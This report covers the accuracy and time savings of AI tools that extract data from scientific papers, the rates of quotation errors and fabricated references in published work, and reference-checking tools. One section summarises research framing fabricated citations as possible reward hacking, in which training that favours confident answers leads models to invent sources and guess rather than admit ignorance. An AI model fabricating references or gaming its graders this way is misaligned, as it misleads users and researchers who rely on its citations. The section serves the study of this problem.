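The Penn State team also found a consistent relationship across more than 100 foods between the dielectric constant (how much electrical energy a food stores) and the loss factor (how much it turns into heat). Xu Zhou, who led the work, said nobody had reported the relationship before because collecting so much data by hand was too hard. The finding is mild evidence that the extraction worked, because random errors would tend to blur the pattern. But a systematic error could create such a pattern, for instance if some of the source papers had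 calculated one property from the other. If the dataset records where each value came from, the team can look for this by checking the papers behind the points that fit best.

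## How accurate is AI at extracting data from papers, and how much time does it save?

Dataset Curator has no confirmed test results, so the best guide to its accuracy is how well similar systems have done. Most tests of those systems come from medicine, where researchers have extracted data by hand for decades and measured how often they make mistakes. They extract the data for systematic reviews, which use a fixed method to collect all the studies on a question. Many reviews include a meta-analysis, which combines the studies' results statistically.

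### How accurate are people?

Researchers measure accuracy by comparing the extracted values with a reference standard, a set of values they accept as correct, usually because several people have checked it. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017), a review of research on human errors, found only six studies. In one of them, by Horton and colleagues, people with little, moderate and substantial experience had median error rates of 24% to 26%. Wrong values accounted for 14 to 16 percentage points, and omissions for 10 to 12. Experience mostly affected speed. The least experienced people took about 200 minutes, and the others took 150 to 180.

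The rates are high partly because the counting is strict. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction*, the plan for a later trial, cites an error rate of about 30% for one person working alone. That rate includes "any small discrepancy from the reference standard", so a missing decimal place could count as much as a wrong number of deaths.

Review teams usually have a second person either check the first person's work or extract all the data again independently and then resolve any differences with the first. Mathes and colleagues found one study that compared these methods. Independent extraction produced fewer errors but took 49 minutes longer on average. They report the difference in errors as 21.7%, but describe it as relative in one place and as percentage points in another, so its size is unclear.

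The trial itself was larger and found almost no difference in error rates. In *A randomized trial provided new evidence on the accuracy and efficiency* (2019), 26 pairs of people each extracted data from six papers. The error rate was 16% when one person checked the other's work and 15% when both worked independently, but independent work took about an hour longer per paper. *Data Abstraction Assistant, a new tool, saves time without compromising the accuracy*, by Saldanha, Smith and colleagues, gave early figures from the same trial. A typical paper had 121 items to extract, which took about 90 minutes with a checker and 142 minutes with two independent extractors.

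One person working alone gets about a quarter of the values wrong by a strict count, and two people still get about one in six or seven wrong. In medicine, this is the accuracy an AI tool has to beat, and it is lower than most readers of systematic reviews would expect.

### What have tests of AI found?

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared data extraction with and without AI in real systematic reviews. Some people extracted data without AI, while others checked a first draft of the extraction by Anthropic's Claude models. The AI-assisted method was 91% accurate, according to *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026). That figure is for Claude and a person together, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of Claude's first drafts.

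Vivekanantha and colleagues tested how well GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro extract data without human help. They gave both models eight papers about repeat surgery on a torn knee ligament in children and adolescents, and asked for 48 values from each paper, 384 in all. For the reference standard, two medical students extracted the data separately and settled their differences, and a surgical resident checked the result. The counts below are totals from the paper's detailed results.

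| Grade | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 328 (85%) | 326 (85%) |
| Partly correct | 31 (8%) | 37 (10%) |
| Incorrect | 25 (7%) | 21 (5%) |

Most of the partly correct answers left out a detail, such as the range that went with an average. The grading was strict, so even a count without its percentage was only partly correct. The more serious errors often assigned a surgical technique to the wrong operation, for example by recording the method used to fix the first graft as the one used for the second. The resident who graded the answers could see which model had produced them, which could have biased the grading.

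The paper reports that at least one of the two models was fully correct on 95% of values, but its detailed results add up to 339 values, or 88%, which is probably the right figure. Even 88% overstates how well the method works, because when the models disagree, someone still has to check the source paper to find out which one is right.

Other tests have gone worse. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics, the AI got 73% of values right on average. About 13% were wrong, 5% were incomplete and 8% were missing. Costs had the highest share of wrong values, 25% on average and 56% in the worst paper. There are several ways to get a cost wrong, because it is only meaningful with its currency, its year and the period it covers.

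The best evidence from outside medicine is about MatrixCurator, which Jariwala, Long-Fox and Berardini built for MorphoBank, an online repository of data on the anatomy of living and extinct species. These data come as matrices of scores, where a 0 or a 1 might record whether an animal has a certain bone. MorphoBank had received 595 files of scores without explanations of what they meant, and the tool retrieves the explanations from the original papers. *How an intern used LLMs to recover missing information* (Morton, 2026) reports that the best version, which ran on Gemini, was 91.82% accurate on average in a single attempt without correction. Two versions with open-source models were only 25% and 30% accurate, so the tool's usefulness evidently depends on the model.

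MorphoBank has used MatrixCurator on more than 400 papers and over 35,000 entries. At the tested accuracy, about 2,900 of those entries would have been wrong before anyone checked them.

MatrixCurator's 92% can't be compared directly with the 75% of a person working alone, because the papers, the values and the rules for counting errors were all different. A fairer test uses the same set of papers for work with and without AI. *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* did this on a small scale with LEADS, a model for medical literature. Two medical researchers each did 360 extraction tasks from 90 papers on clinical trials, and could see LEADS's answers for half of the tasks. They were 85% accurate with LEADS and 80% without it. With only two people, the gap could partly reflect who they were.

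The human extraction used as the reference standard can also be wrong. *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* (Sercombe, Bryant and Wilson, 2025) compared a customised ChatGPT with human extraction in two reviews and found agreement of 91% and 89%. If the people had made mistakes in 9% of the values, a perfect tool would also have scored 91%. A tool can also score too high if it makes the same mistakes as the people. Settling this requires checking the papers for every disagreement and for a sample of the agreements.

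Antigravity now offers newer models, such as Gemini 4, than most of these tests used. Current models probably do better, but it is hard to say how much better on scientific papers.

### Omissions, wrong values and inventions

MatrixCurator made the three kinds of error that matter most in a dataset: omissions, wrong values and invented values. It missed information in dense or irregular tables, and it matched descriptions to the wrong features when section headings repeated across pages. It also sometimes made up plausible states for a feature when the paper described the feature without listing its possible states.

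An invented value is the easiest of the three errors to catch if the tool has to record a source, because the cited page won't contain the value. Invented values also seem fairly rare. Elicit, which sells a tool for systematic reviews, reports a rate of 1.0% for its own tool, though at that rate a dataset of 5,000 values would still contain 50 invented ones.

Wrong values are harder to catch because the number does appear in the paper, so a quick look at the page seems to confirm it. The checker has to read the headings and footnotes to see that it belongs to another group of patients. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro made this kind of mistake with the two knee operations.

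An overlooked experiment is harder to notice than a missing value. An empty cell in the "Temperature" column prompts someone to look for the temperature, but an experiment the tool missed entirely leaves no empty cell. To find it, a person would have to read the paper, which is most of the work the tool was supposed to save.

### Why are tables and figures harder than text?

A sentence such as "the drug bound the protein with a Kd of 25 nM at 25 °C" gives the drug, protein, value, unit and temperature together. In a table, the same value is just "25". The drug's name is at the start of the row, the protein's name is at the top of the column, and the temperature may be in a footnote. If the model is off by one row, it extracts a plausible number that belongs to a different drug.

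A single error can also affect many values. If a table continues on a second page and the model skips one entry in the column of drug names, every value below that point is assigned to the wrong drug. MatrixCurator's mismatches were of this general kind.

With figures, the model also has to see accurately, and even recent models do badly on some visual tasks, particularly counting. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions, the tested models scored between 4.6% and 27.5% on counting. The questions were hard (all eight models failed on 16% of them in all three attempts) and were not about scientific papers. But reading a graph often involves counting, for instance to work out which gridline a bar reaches or how many points an average includes.

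*Lost in Perception* (2026) tested five models on physics and geometry problems with diagrams and found that errors in reading the diagram carried through the rest of the solution. When the researchers supplied a correct description of the diagram, the models solved a substantial share of the problems they had failed. None of the five was a leading model, but the result suggests that, when building a dataset, reading the number correctly from the figure or finding it in a supplementary spreadsheet is a better use of effort than elaborate checks afterwards.

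### What 95% accuracy means for a dataset

Suppose a tool is 95% accurate per value, which is better than most of the results above. A dataset of 5,000 values then contains about 250 errors. If each row has ten values and errors occur independently, the chance that a whole row is right is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

So about 40% of the rows have at least one error. The share of good rows falls quickly as accuracy drops.

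| Accuracy per value | Errors in 5,000 values | Rows of ten that are wholly right |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50 | 90% |
| 95% | 250 | 60% |
| 91% | 450 | 39% |
| 85% | 750 | 20% |

In practice, errors cluster because some papers are much harder than others. In the test by Vivekanantha and colleagues, both models were fully correct on 90% of the values in the easiest paper and 60% in the hardest. This clustering means that more rows are wholly right than the table suggests. In the extreme case, all 250 errors would fall in 25 rows and the other 475 rows would be perfect, which would help a scientist who knew which 25 rows had the errors.

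How much harm the errors do depends more on their direction than on their number. Take the binding dataset from the previous section, and suppose that 5% of the Kd values are wrong by a factor of 1,000, which is 3 units on the logarithmic pKd scale. If the errors are scattered, with some too high and some too low, they mostly cancel out in an average. If they share a cause, such as a script that turns every µM from one publisher into mM, they all push the same way. For a share $p$ of wrong values, an error of size $d$ and $n$ values in total, the average moves by about

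$$\text{scattered: } d\sqrt{\frac{p}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{shared: } d \times p$$

With 500 values, scattered errors typically move the average pKd by 0.03, which changes the average Kd by about 7%. Shared errors lower the average pKd by 0.15, which makes the average Kd 41% too high. Collecting 5,000 values reduces the effect of scattered errors to about 2%, but shared errors still make the average Kd 41% too high, and the larger dataset makes that wrong average look more certain.

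For example, a common mistake in medicine is to record a standard error as a standard deviation. Papers often print results as "5 ± 2" without saying which of the two the 2 is. The standard deviation describes how much patients differ, while the standard error describes how precisely the study measured the average, and equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of patients. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 5 units in a trial with 100 patients in each group and a standard deviation of 20. The standard error for each group is then 2. To compare trials, reviewers often divide the effect by the standard deviation, which gives 0.25, a small effect. If the dataset lists the standard error as the standard deviation, they get 2.5, which is ten times larger and would be extraordinary for any drug.

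People make this mistake as well. Mathes and colleagues describe a check of 42 systematic reviews that found errors in half of them. About 23% of the errors were this kind of misinterpretation. All the errors changed the numerical results, but the team that did the check thought none affected a review's conclusions. Another team repeated 27 meta-analyses and, in 63% of them, found noticeable errors in the figures for at least one of the two trials it rechecked.

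AI can make shared errors more likely, because one model with one set of instructions will tend to treat every ambiguous "±" the same way, while ten people extracting data for a review would have different habits. Running the same model again doesn't help much. *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline* measured reliability by running each extraction ten times and finding the largest share of identical answers. That is a good test for random slips, but a model that always misreads "±" would still score highly.

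Using a second model from another company is a better check, but it still misses some errors. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both gave partly correct answers for 28 values, and their answers matched in nearly all of these cases. As a result, about 8% of the answers they agreed on were incomplete, and a scientist who looked only at disagreements would have missed them.

Scattered errors matter more when the scientist is looking for an extreme value. Sorting 5,000 drugs by Kd to find the tightest binder puts the worst misreadings at the top, because a value that is 1,000 times too low ranks above every real one. Checking the top 20 rows against the papers takes a few minutes and should come before any experiment.

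### Do weeks of work become hours?

Abdullahi reports Google's claim that Dataset Curator cuts the time needed from "weeks to hours". The claim is hard to test directly because it is unconfirmed how many papers it refers to and whether the hours include checking the table.

Part of the difference may also come from whether one counts hours of work or calendar time. In *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, Jensen, Danielsen and colleagues (2025) had the model extract 242 values from 11 papers, which took 3.5 hours. People had needed 25 to 30 hours for the same job, spread over six or seven weeks of part-time work. Comparing 3.5 hours with seven weeks makes the saving look much larger than it was. In hours of work, ChatGPT was seven to nine times faster, which is still a big saving, but this leaves out the time needed to check its answers.

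Savings are much smaller in studies that include a person's time with the AI's output.

| Study | Without AI | With AI | Time saved | What the AI time covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | 25–30 hours for 11 papers | 3.5 hours | 86–88% | Extraction only |
| Sercombe and colleagues | About 36 minutes per paper | Under 14 minutes | About 61% | Extraction and human review |
| *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* | 114 seconds per task | 83 seconds | 27% | A person working with the AI's answers |
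| *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* | 34.5 minutes per task | 27.5 minutes | 20% | A person working with AI |

Sercombe and colleagues' customised ChatGPT took 26.6 seconds per paper, so human review took up nearly all of the 14 minutes. A model ten times faster would have saved less than half a minute more.

The last study in the table was a randomised trial on emerging infectious diseases in which participants worked both with and without AI. It reports that AI saved 7.9 minutes, or 23%, which is slightly more than the difference between its two averages. The saving was not statistically significant, and the true effect could be anything from 1.5 minutes lost to 17 minutes saved. Accuracy was 100% with and without AI, which suggests the task was easy. Gartlehner and colleagues' study would be a useful addition here, but Vivekanantha and colleagues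 quote a median of 41 minutes per study from it, which could be either the time taken or the time saved.

A rough calculation suggests that Google's claim of "weeks to hours" is believable for a first table. Suppose a scientist wants 121 values from each of 200 papers. At the 90 minutes per paper that Saldanha and colleagues measured for one person plus a checker, the job would take 300 hours, or seven and a half weeks of full-time work. GPT-5.2 took about 200 seconds per paper in the orthopaedic test, so it would produce a first table in around 11 hours, or less if several copies ran at once.

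For a checked table, a saving of 27% would reduce the 300 hours to about 220, and a saving of 61% would reduce them to about 117. Saving weeks of work is well worth having, but the scientist would still need roughly three to five and a half weeks.

Better links from each value to its source could shorten the checking. The 200 papers contain 24,200 values, and comparing them all with their sources would take 67 hours at an optimistic 10 seconds each. A dataset of 5,000 values would take 14 hours. So the claim could hold even with full checking if the dataset is fairly small and each link opens the right cell or table. Elicit similarly concedes that looking up every value by hand uses up much of the time that AI saves, but says that its own product's links to the source solve the problem.

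The 2019 trial gives some reason to doubt that. One of its methods used software that linked each value to its place in the paper. Checking with these links took 20 minutes longer per paper than ordinary checking, and the error rate was 17% instead of 16%. The extra time probably went into creating the links by hand, which an AI tool would do automatically. But the links didn't make the checkers any more accurate, and a link is not much help to someone who finds the right table but misunderstands it.

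Vivekanantha and colleagues' half hour doesn't include the time they spent beforehand writing their schema, instructions and scripts. According to Tay's AI Search Evidence Wiki, which collects studies of such tools, writing prompts and checking the output can offset the gains. The preparation takes about as long for 10 papers as for 600, so a tool like Dataset Curator should save the most time on large datasets. For 10 papers, it may be quicker to copy the values by hand.

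### How much human checking is enough?

The people who run scientific databases mostly want to keep a person in charge. The London meeting where participants called human expertise essential was a session of the Research Data Alliance, an international organisation that promotes the sharing of research data. It took place on 7 October 2026 and included speakers from repositories for chemistry, crystallography and archaeology. According to Macneil, the participants saw extracting data from articles, patents and even handwritten laboratory notebooks as a promising use of AI. Some repositories already use AI for parts of their work and others are testing it, but they are generally cautious. They suggested that "AI-supported human curation" may describe their work more accurately.

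This view came from a meeting, and curators have an interest in their work being valued, but the measured error rates support it. At MorphoBank, for example, curators check every description that MatrixCurator extracts against the original paper before it enters the repository. Morton says this is quicker than typing the descriptions, though she gives no times.

MorphoBank has built a newer version of the tool into its website for researchers to use on their own papers, and encourages them to check each description before publishing. Some will check less carefully than a professional curator would, especially after the first 50 descriptions turn out to be right. Psychologists call this tendency to trust a machine's answer because it is usually correct automation bias, and Vivekanantha and colleagues also warn about it.

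A scientist who can't check every value can estimate the error rate from a random sample. If a sample of 200 values contains 10 errors, the rate in the whole dataset is probably between 2% and 8%. If a sample of 300 contains none, the rate is very likely below 1%, and checking that many takes less than an hour at 10 seconds per value. It is better to sample from each publisher and each type of source, because a shared error may affect only scanned tables or only one journal. Sampling the table won't reveal missing rows, so the scientist should also pick a few papers at random and extract their data from scratch, without looking at the agent's results.

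## How often are citations in scientific papers wrong?

About one in six citations in medical papers don't fully support the claim attached to them. Nearly all the evidence for this comes from papers written before ChatGPT existed. Most of the recent alarm is about references invented by AI, which are much rarer but have increased quickly since 2024.

### Three kinds of fault

The mildest error is a wrong detail in a reference, such as a misspelled author name or an incorrect page number. Readers can usually still find the paper.

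A fabricated reference describes a work that doesn't exist. Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, nearly published one. In an interview with 林 (*AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, 2026), Topaz says he used a chatbot to polish a commentary and then checked every citation because he knew the risk. The journal's editor still questioned one reference, which the chatbot had invented.

A quotation error occurs when a paper cites a real work that does not support its claim. Researchers in this field call any claim attributed to a source a "quotation", with or without quotation marks. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) gives two examples from an early study. In the minor error, a paper referred to 42 patients, but its source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. In the major error, a paper stated that immediate memory is intact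 in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder. This error was major because the cited sources never mentioned the syndrome and so gave the claim no support.

### Quotation errors

Researchers measure quotation errors by sampling citations from journals and comparing each claim with the paper it cites. In *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (2015), Jergas and Baethge pooled the results of 28 such studies. Their 2025 update pooled 46, covering 32,074 quotations.

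| | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Studies pooled | 28 | 46 |
| All quotation errors | 25.4% | 16.9% |
| Major errors | 11.9% | 8.0% |
| Minor errors | 11.5% | 7.8% |

The rate fell from 25.4% to 16.9% because of a change in how it was calculated. Authors often cite the same paper more than once, on average 1.56 times. Suppose a manuscript has 100 references, quotes them 156 times, and contains 25 errors. The error rate is 25% per reference but 16% per quotation. Many of the original studies reported only the number of references, so for the update Baethge and Jergas estimated the number of quotations in 22 of them. When they recalculated the 28 older studies in the same way, the rate was 17.0%. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* had already made a similar correction and arrived at 14.5% for original research articles.

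Baethge and Jergas found no trend in the error rate of quotations published from 1984 to 2022. Looking up a source became far easier over those years, but this apparently didn't make authors more accurate. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so AI writing tools can explain almost none of these errors.

Error rates vary widely between studies. Baethge and Jergas estimate that a new study could find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. Some of that variation probably comes from how strict the raters were, since deciding whether a source supports a claim takes judgment. Agreement between raters was good but not perfect in the seven studies that measured it, averaging 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

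The true rate may also be higher than 16.9%. The average error rate was 21.5% in studies where the number of quotations was known, and 12.7% in studies where it had to be estimated. The two groups may differ in other ways, but Baethge and Jergas think 16.9% is more likely to be too low than too high.

They also found that 5.3% of quotations were secondary, meaning the cited paper was only repeating someone else's result. For example, an author might cite a review article for how common a disease is instead of the study that measured it. Many researchers treat this as an error because it doesn't lead readers to the original evidence and it credits the wrong people. It also lets mistakes spread, since the review may have misquoted the original.

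On these averages, a manuscript with 60 references would contain about 94 quotations, of which 16 would be wrong in some way, including seven or eight that are seriously wrong. Papers in journals with a higher impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal) have slightly lower error rates, but the relationship is weak. All of this evidence is from medicine, and the rate in physics or economics could be quite different.

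### Why do language models invent references?

A language model writes a reference like any other text, one piece at a time, with each piece likely to follow the ones before it. References to a famous paper appear so often in the training text that the most likely continuation is usually correct. For a paper that few people cite, the model may have learned which surnames, journals and title words are typical of the subject without learning the reference itself. It then produces a plausible author, title and year, and nothing in the process checks whether such a paper exists.

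Training can make this worse. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, summarizes an argument that Kalai and colleagues made in 2025, that the usual ways of training and testing models reward confident guesses over admissions of ignorance. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with only a 10% chance of being right still gains by guessing. If a wrong answer instead costs $k$ points, a guess with probability $p$ of being right earns on average

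$$p - k(1-p)$$

which is above zero only when $p > k/(1+k)$. With a penalty of one point, the model should guess only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

Naboulsi tested how training and prompts affect fabrication, using 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine. A third of the questions had well-known sources, a third had real but rarely cited ones, and a third had no correct source. The models were fairly small, and anyone can download them. Versions trained only to predict text had a fabrication rate of 4.8%, and the further training that turns such models into assistants raised it to 56.7%. These rates are much higher than normal use would produce, because any reference given for the last third was bound to be fabricated.

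Asking for citations also made the assistants fabricate many more of them, but had no such effect on most of the untrained versions. The difference between the two effects was 48 percentage points in the first 12 models and about 42 when Naboulsi added three more. Longer answers explained only part of this difference. Naboulsi built an automatic judge that scored answers on the surface features of their citations, without checking that the cited works existed. It scored the assistants' answers higher 86% of the time, mostly because they cited more.

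If companies train models on ratings from people who count references but don't look them up, the models could learn to invent references. Naboulsi does not claim to have proved this. Assistants might instead fabricate more because they are better at following instructions to cite something. A prediction that the increase would be largest where the pressure to fabricate was greatest also turned out wrong.

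Leading models still differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often a model guessed instead of declining to answer, among the questions it failed to answer correctly. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), the firm reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort (a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers), 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The following month, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, it reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The test covers factual knowledge, not references, so 59% is not the share of references that GPT-6.2 Astra invents. But the differences between models suggest that how often a model guesses depends partly on its developer's choices.

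Search reduces fabrication because the model doesn't have to generate the reference from memory. The tool retrieves a record from an index, and ordinary code can copy the title and authors from that record into the reference list. Tay tested 100 references from academic search tools of this kind, such as Consensus, Undermind and Elicit, and concluded that they almost never invent one. But the tools still repeated small mistakes from the index. They also cited real papers for claims that those papers don't support, and these quotation errors were already a more common problem than fabrication.

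A tool that searches for sources can still make errors if it doesn't use what it finds. Naboulsi cites an error rate of 17% to 33% for commercial legal research tools that search a database of cases before they answer, though the study behind that figure also counted real cases that the tools described wrongly.

### How many fabricated references reach published papers?

Several teams published counts of wrong citations in 2026. The first to attract wide attention came from GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, describes the company's scan of papers from NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem checked NeurIPS and three other computer science conferences in *Phantom References* (2026). Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe checked language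 technology conferences in *HalluCitation Matters* (2026). *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) covers computing education research.

Two much larger counts covered papers in general archives. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), Yin and five co-authors analyzed papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, PubMed Central and SSRN, a preprint server mainly for the social sciences. Topaz's team searched PubMed Central alone and published its results in *The Lancet* in May.

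| Count | Papers covered | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shmatko and colleagues | 4,841 of 5,290 accepted at NeurIPS 2025 | GPTZero's own detector | At least 100 fabricated references |
| Russinovich and colleagues | Accepted papers from ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and USENIX Security | Automatic lookup in several indexes, then a web search | In 2025, about 1 in 20 papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security had two or more |
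| Sakai and colleagues | All papers at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP in 2024 and 2025 | Search for references that match no existing work | Nearly 300 papers with at least one |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | Papers on computing education | Manual check of 464 suspicious references | 30 fabricated references in 14 papers |
| Yin and co-authors | 2.5 million papers with 111 million references | Titles that don't exist, minus the rate before AI | 146,932 fabricated references in 2025 |
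| Topaz's team, in 林 | About 2.5 million biomedical papers | Automatic screening, with human checks of the results | 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 56.9 in early 2026 |

The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports that GPTZero found 100 fake references in 51 NeurIPS papers, while Fortune (2026) and *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) give a count of at least 53 papers. Either count is about 1% of the conference's papers. Russinovich and colleagues found about 5%, even though they counted only papers with at least two bad references. One likely reason is that they also included real titles with substantially wrong author lists. They describe their cases as "likely" fabrications, whereas GPTZero reported a minimum number of confirmed ones.

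At least three reviewers read each of the NeurIPS papers. According to Fortune, some of the fabricated references combined parts of several real papers under a believable title, and a reviewer who knows the field could easily mistake one for a real paper they hadn't read. Others had an invented author or a link that led nowhere, and anyone who clicked such a link would have noticed.

A reference may match nothing in an index because it is fabricated, the index is incomplete, or the author mistyped the title. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (preLights, 2026), a short review of work by Yin and co-authors, explains that they measured how often references went unmatched before language models were in common use, then subtracted that rate from later ones. The excess began to grow in mid-2024. This method estimates the total well but can't identify which references are fabricated, and it misses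 any reference with a real title and false authors.

Topaz's team screened more than 97 million references, so even a tiny false-alarm rate would have produced far more false alarms than real cases. Topaz reports that the system was 91% accurate. This is presumably the share of flagged references that human reviewers confirmed, because a 9% error rate across all 97 million would mean almost nine million mistakes.

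GPTZero's count works out to about 207 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, nearly four times the latest rate in biomedicine. Quotation errors are far more common than either rate. The papers that Topaz's team screened had about 39 references each. If those papers cite each reference 1.56 times and 8% of the quotations contain major errors, 10,000 papers contain roughly 49,000 major errors, or more than 800 for every fabricated reference at the biomedical rate. The comparison is rough because the error and fabrication rates come from different sets of papers, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

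A fabricated reference is still worse than an average quotation error in one respect, because it shows that none of the authors opened the source, which casts doubt on the rest of the paper. Fabricated references also tend to stay in the literature. Topaz's team reports that 98.4% of the affected papers had been neither corrected nor retracted. Yin and co-authors report that the invented references disproportionately credit men and already prominent scholars.

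### Do newer models invent fewer?

In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and tried to find every work it cited. GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of the references, and GPT-4 had fabricated 18%. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, gave the same prompts to recent models and found that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a reference, though some other models still did. They classify the 2023 finding as "expired", meaning that the trend across 20 models has fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less, which here is 11% or below. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, interprets their results as showing that the best models' fabrication rates are at or close to zero.

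Yet the number of fabricated references in published papers was still rising in early 2026. At SIGCSE TS, the largest computing education conference, *Testing Our Foundations* found 3 in the 2025 proceedings and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. This is partly because authors finish a paper months before it appears and may have used a model that was already old. Many more people also use AI to write. Yin and co-authors found the most fabricated references in fields that had adopted AI quickly, in text with signs of AI writing, and among small teams of early-career authors.

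Even a good model can add many bad references if enough people rely on it. If 100,000 papers each included 20 unchecked references from a model that invents one in 200, they would contain 10,000 fabricated references. The published counts end too early to show whether better models have begun to reduce the number of fabricated references.

### Who is responsible?

Publishers hold authors responsible, whatever tool they used. Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which since 2023 have barred journals from listing chatbots as authors and required human authors to take responsibility for anything AI contributed.

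arXiv has attached a penalty to the same principle. In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban where a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check a language model's output. FlowingData (2026) reproduces the announcement, which says that each author takes full responsibility for all of a paper's contents. On that principle, a co-author who only ran the statistics answers for the reference list too.

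Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it on a large scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Checking for fabricated references, at least, shouldn't be too expensive. Russinovich and colleagues spent about 4 cents per paper in one of their scans. At that rate, checking all the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 would cost a little over $200. *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?* (Jones, 2026) reports that arXiv has since also capped the number of papers one person can submit.

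The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) went further than most conferences by rejecting more than 100 papers it had already accepted for its 2026 meeting. During final checks, an automated system flagged suspicious references, and senior organizers confirmed by hand that the cited works did not exist. ACL treated these references as the same violation whether a person or a model had written them. It later decided that the authors would have to go through the normal resubmission process.

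Journals have been slower, judging by how few of the affected biomedical papers they have corrected. Topaz wants them to check references automatically before peer review. The editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* went beyond correcting the record by emailing the scholar Sarah S. Richardson about a fabricated citation that involved her work, as she recalls in Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026).

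Authors will rarely receive these penalties for quotation errors. It is easy to prove that a cited paper doesn't exist, but authors can often argue about whether a real one supports their claim, and a quotation error looks the same whether a person or a model made it. But ACL tells authors to check manually that every source exists and is relevant, so a clean report from a tool such as Citation Checker would not be enough.

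## How does Citation Checker judge whether a paper supports a claim?

Mazumdar and colleagues and Abdullahi both describe the purpose of Citation Checker. Its inputs, the order of its steps, its verdicts, the evidence it shows and any test results are unconfirmed.

Google has published results from its own audit of references in papers by a different system, Google Research's *Science One Framework*, which carries out research projects by itself. The audit looked up references in scholarly databases to see whether they exist. Every reference in the framework's papers pointed to a real paper, while up to 21% of references in competing systems were fabricated. These results don't show how well Citation Checker can tell whether a real paper supports a claim.

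Developers of similar tools have given more detail than Google has, and most of these tools follow the same steps. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) presents a tool for peer reviewers, who rarely have time to open the papers a manuscript cites. Turner's skill, also named Citation Checker, is for authors. The table compares both with what Google has confirmed about its own tool.

| Step | Google's Citation Checker | RefVerifier | Turner's skill |
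|---|---|---|---|
| Split the text into claims | Inferred | Code finds the citations and a model separates the claims | An agent works through the citing sentences |
| Match claims to references | Inferred | Yes | Yes, and reports mismatches |
| Confirm that the work exists | Inferred | Three catalogues | Seven named databases, and others |
| Obtain the text | Inferred | Free copies or the user's uploads | Free copies or the user's own PDFs |
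| Find the relevant passages | Inferred | A model reads the whole paper | An agent looks for them |
| Compare claim with paper | Confirmed | Yes | Yes |
| Give a verdict and a reason | Form unconfirmed | Four verdicts, with an explanation | Ranked problems, with suggested fixes |

### Splitting the text into claims

A checker first has to find every sentence that cites something. Ordinary code can do this because citations follow a few patterns, such as a number in brackets or a surname and a year. In one test, Mocan and colleagues' code found all 578 citing sentences in clean text. It found only 93% of the citations in the PDFs of ten papers, so LaTeX files are a better input than a PDF when the author has them.

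A language model then works out what each citation is supposed to support. In the sentence "Short sleep is linked to memory problems in adults [3] and children [4]," reference 3 only has to cover adults. RefVerifier assigns each citation only its own part of the sentence, because checking both papers against the whole sentence would raise two false alarms. It also includes neighbouring sentences that rely on the same source, because writers often cite a paper once and then keep describing it.

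Some sentences don't make sense on their own. If one begins "This effect also occurs in rats", the model has to rewrite it to name the effect. If it picks the wrong effect, the tool will check a claim the author never made. RefVerifier flags these sentences and shows its interpretation of each one.

Some tools check only a selection of the claims. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a tool that limits cost by checking only the most important statements, one for every 10,000 characters of the paper and at most ten in total. It would leave at least 84 of the roughly 94 quotations in the previous section's example manuscript unchecked. Anyone who gets a clean report from Google's tool should find out how many citations it checked.

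### Finding the right paper

RefVerifier checks whether a cited work exists by looking it up in Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and Crossref, the main registry of DOIs (permanent identifiers for papers). It marks the reference as validated, suspicious or impossible to validate. The third label is for works such as unpublished manuscripts, which can be real without appearing in any catalogue.

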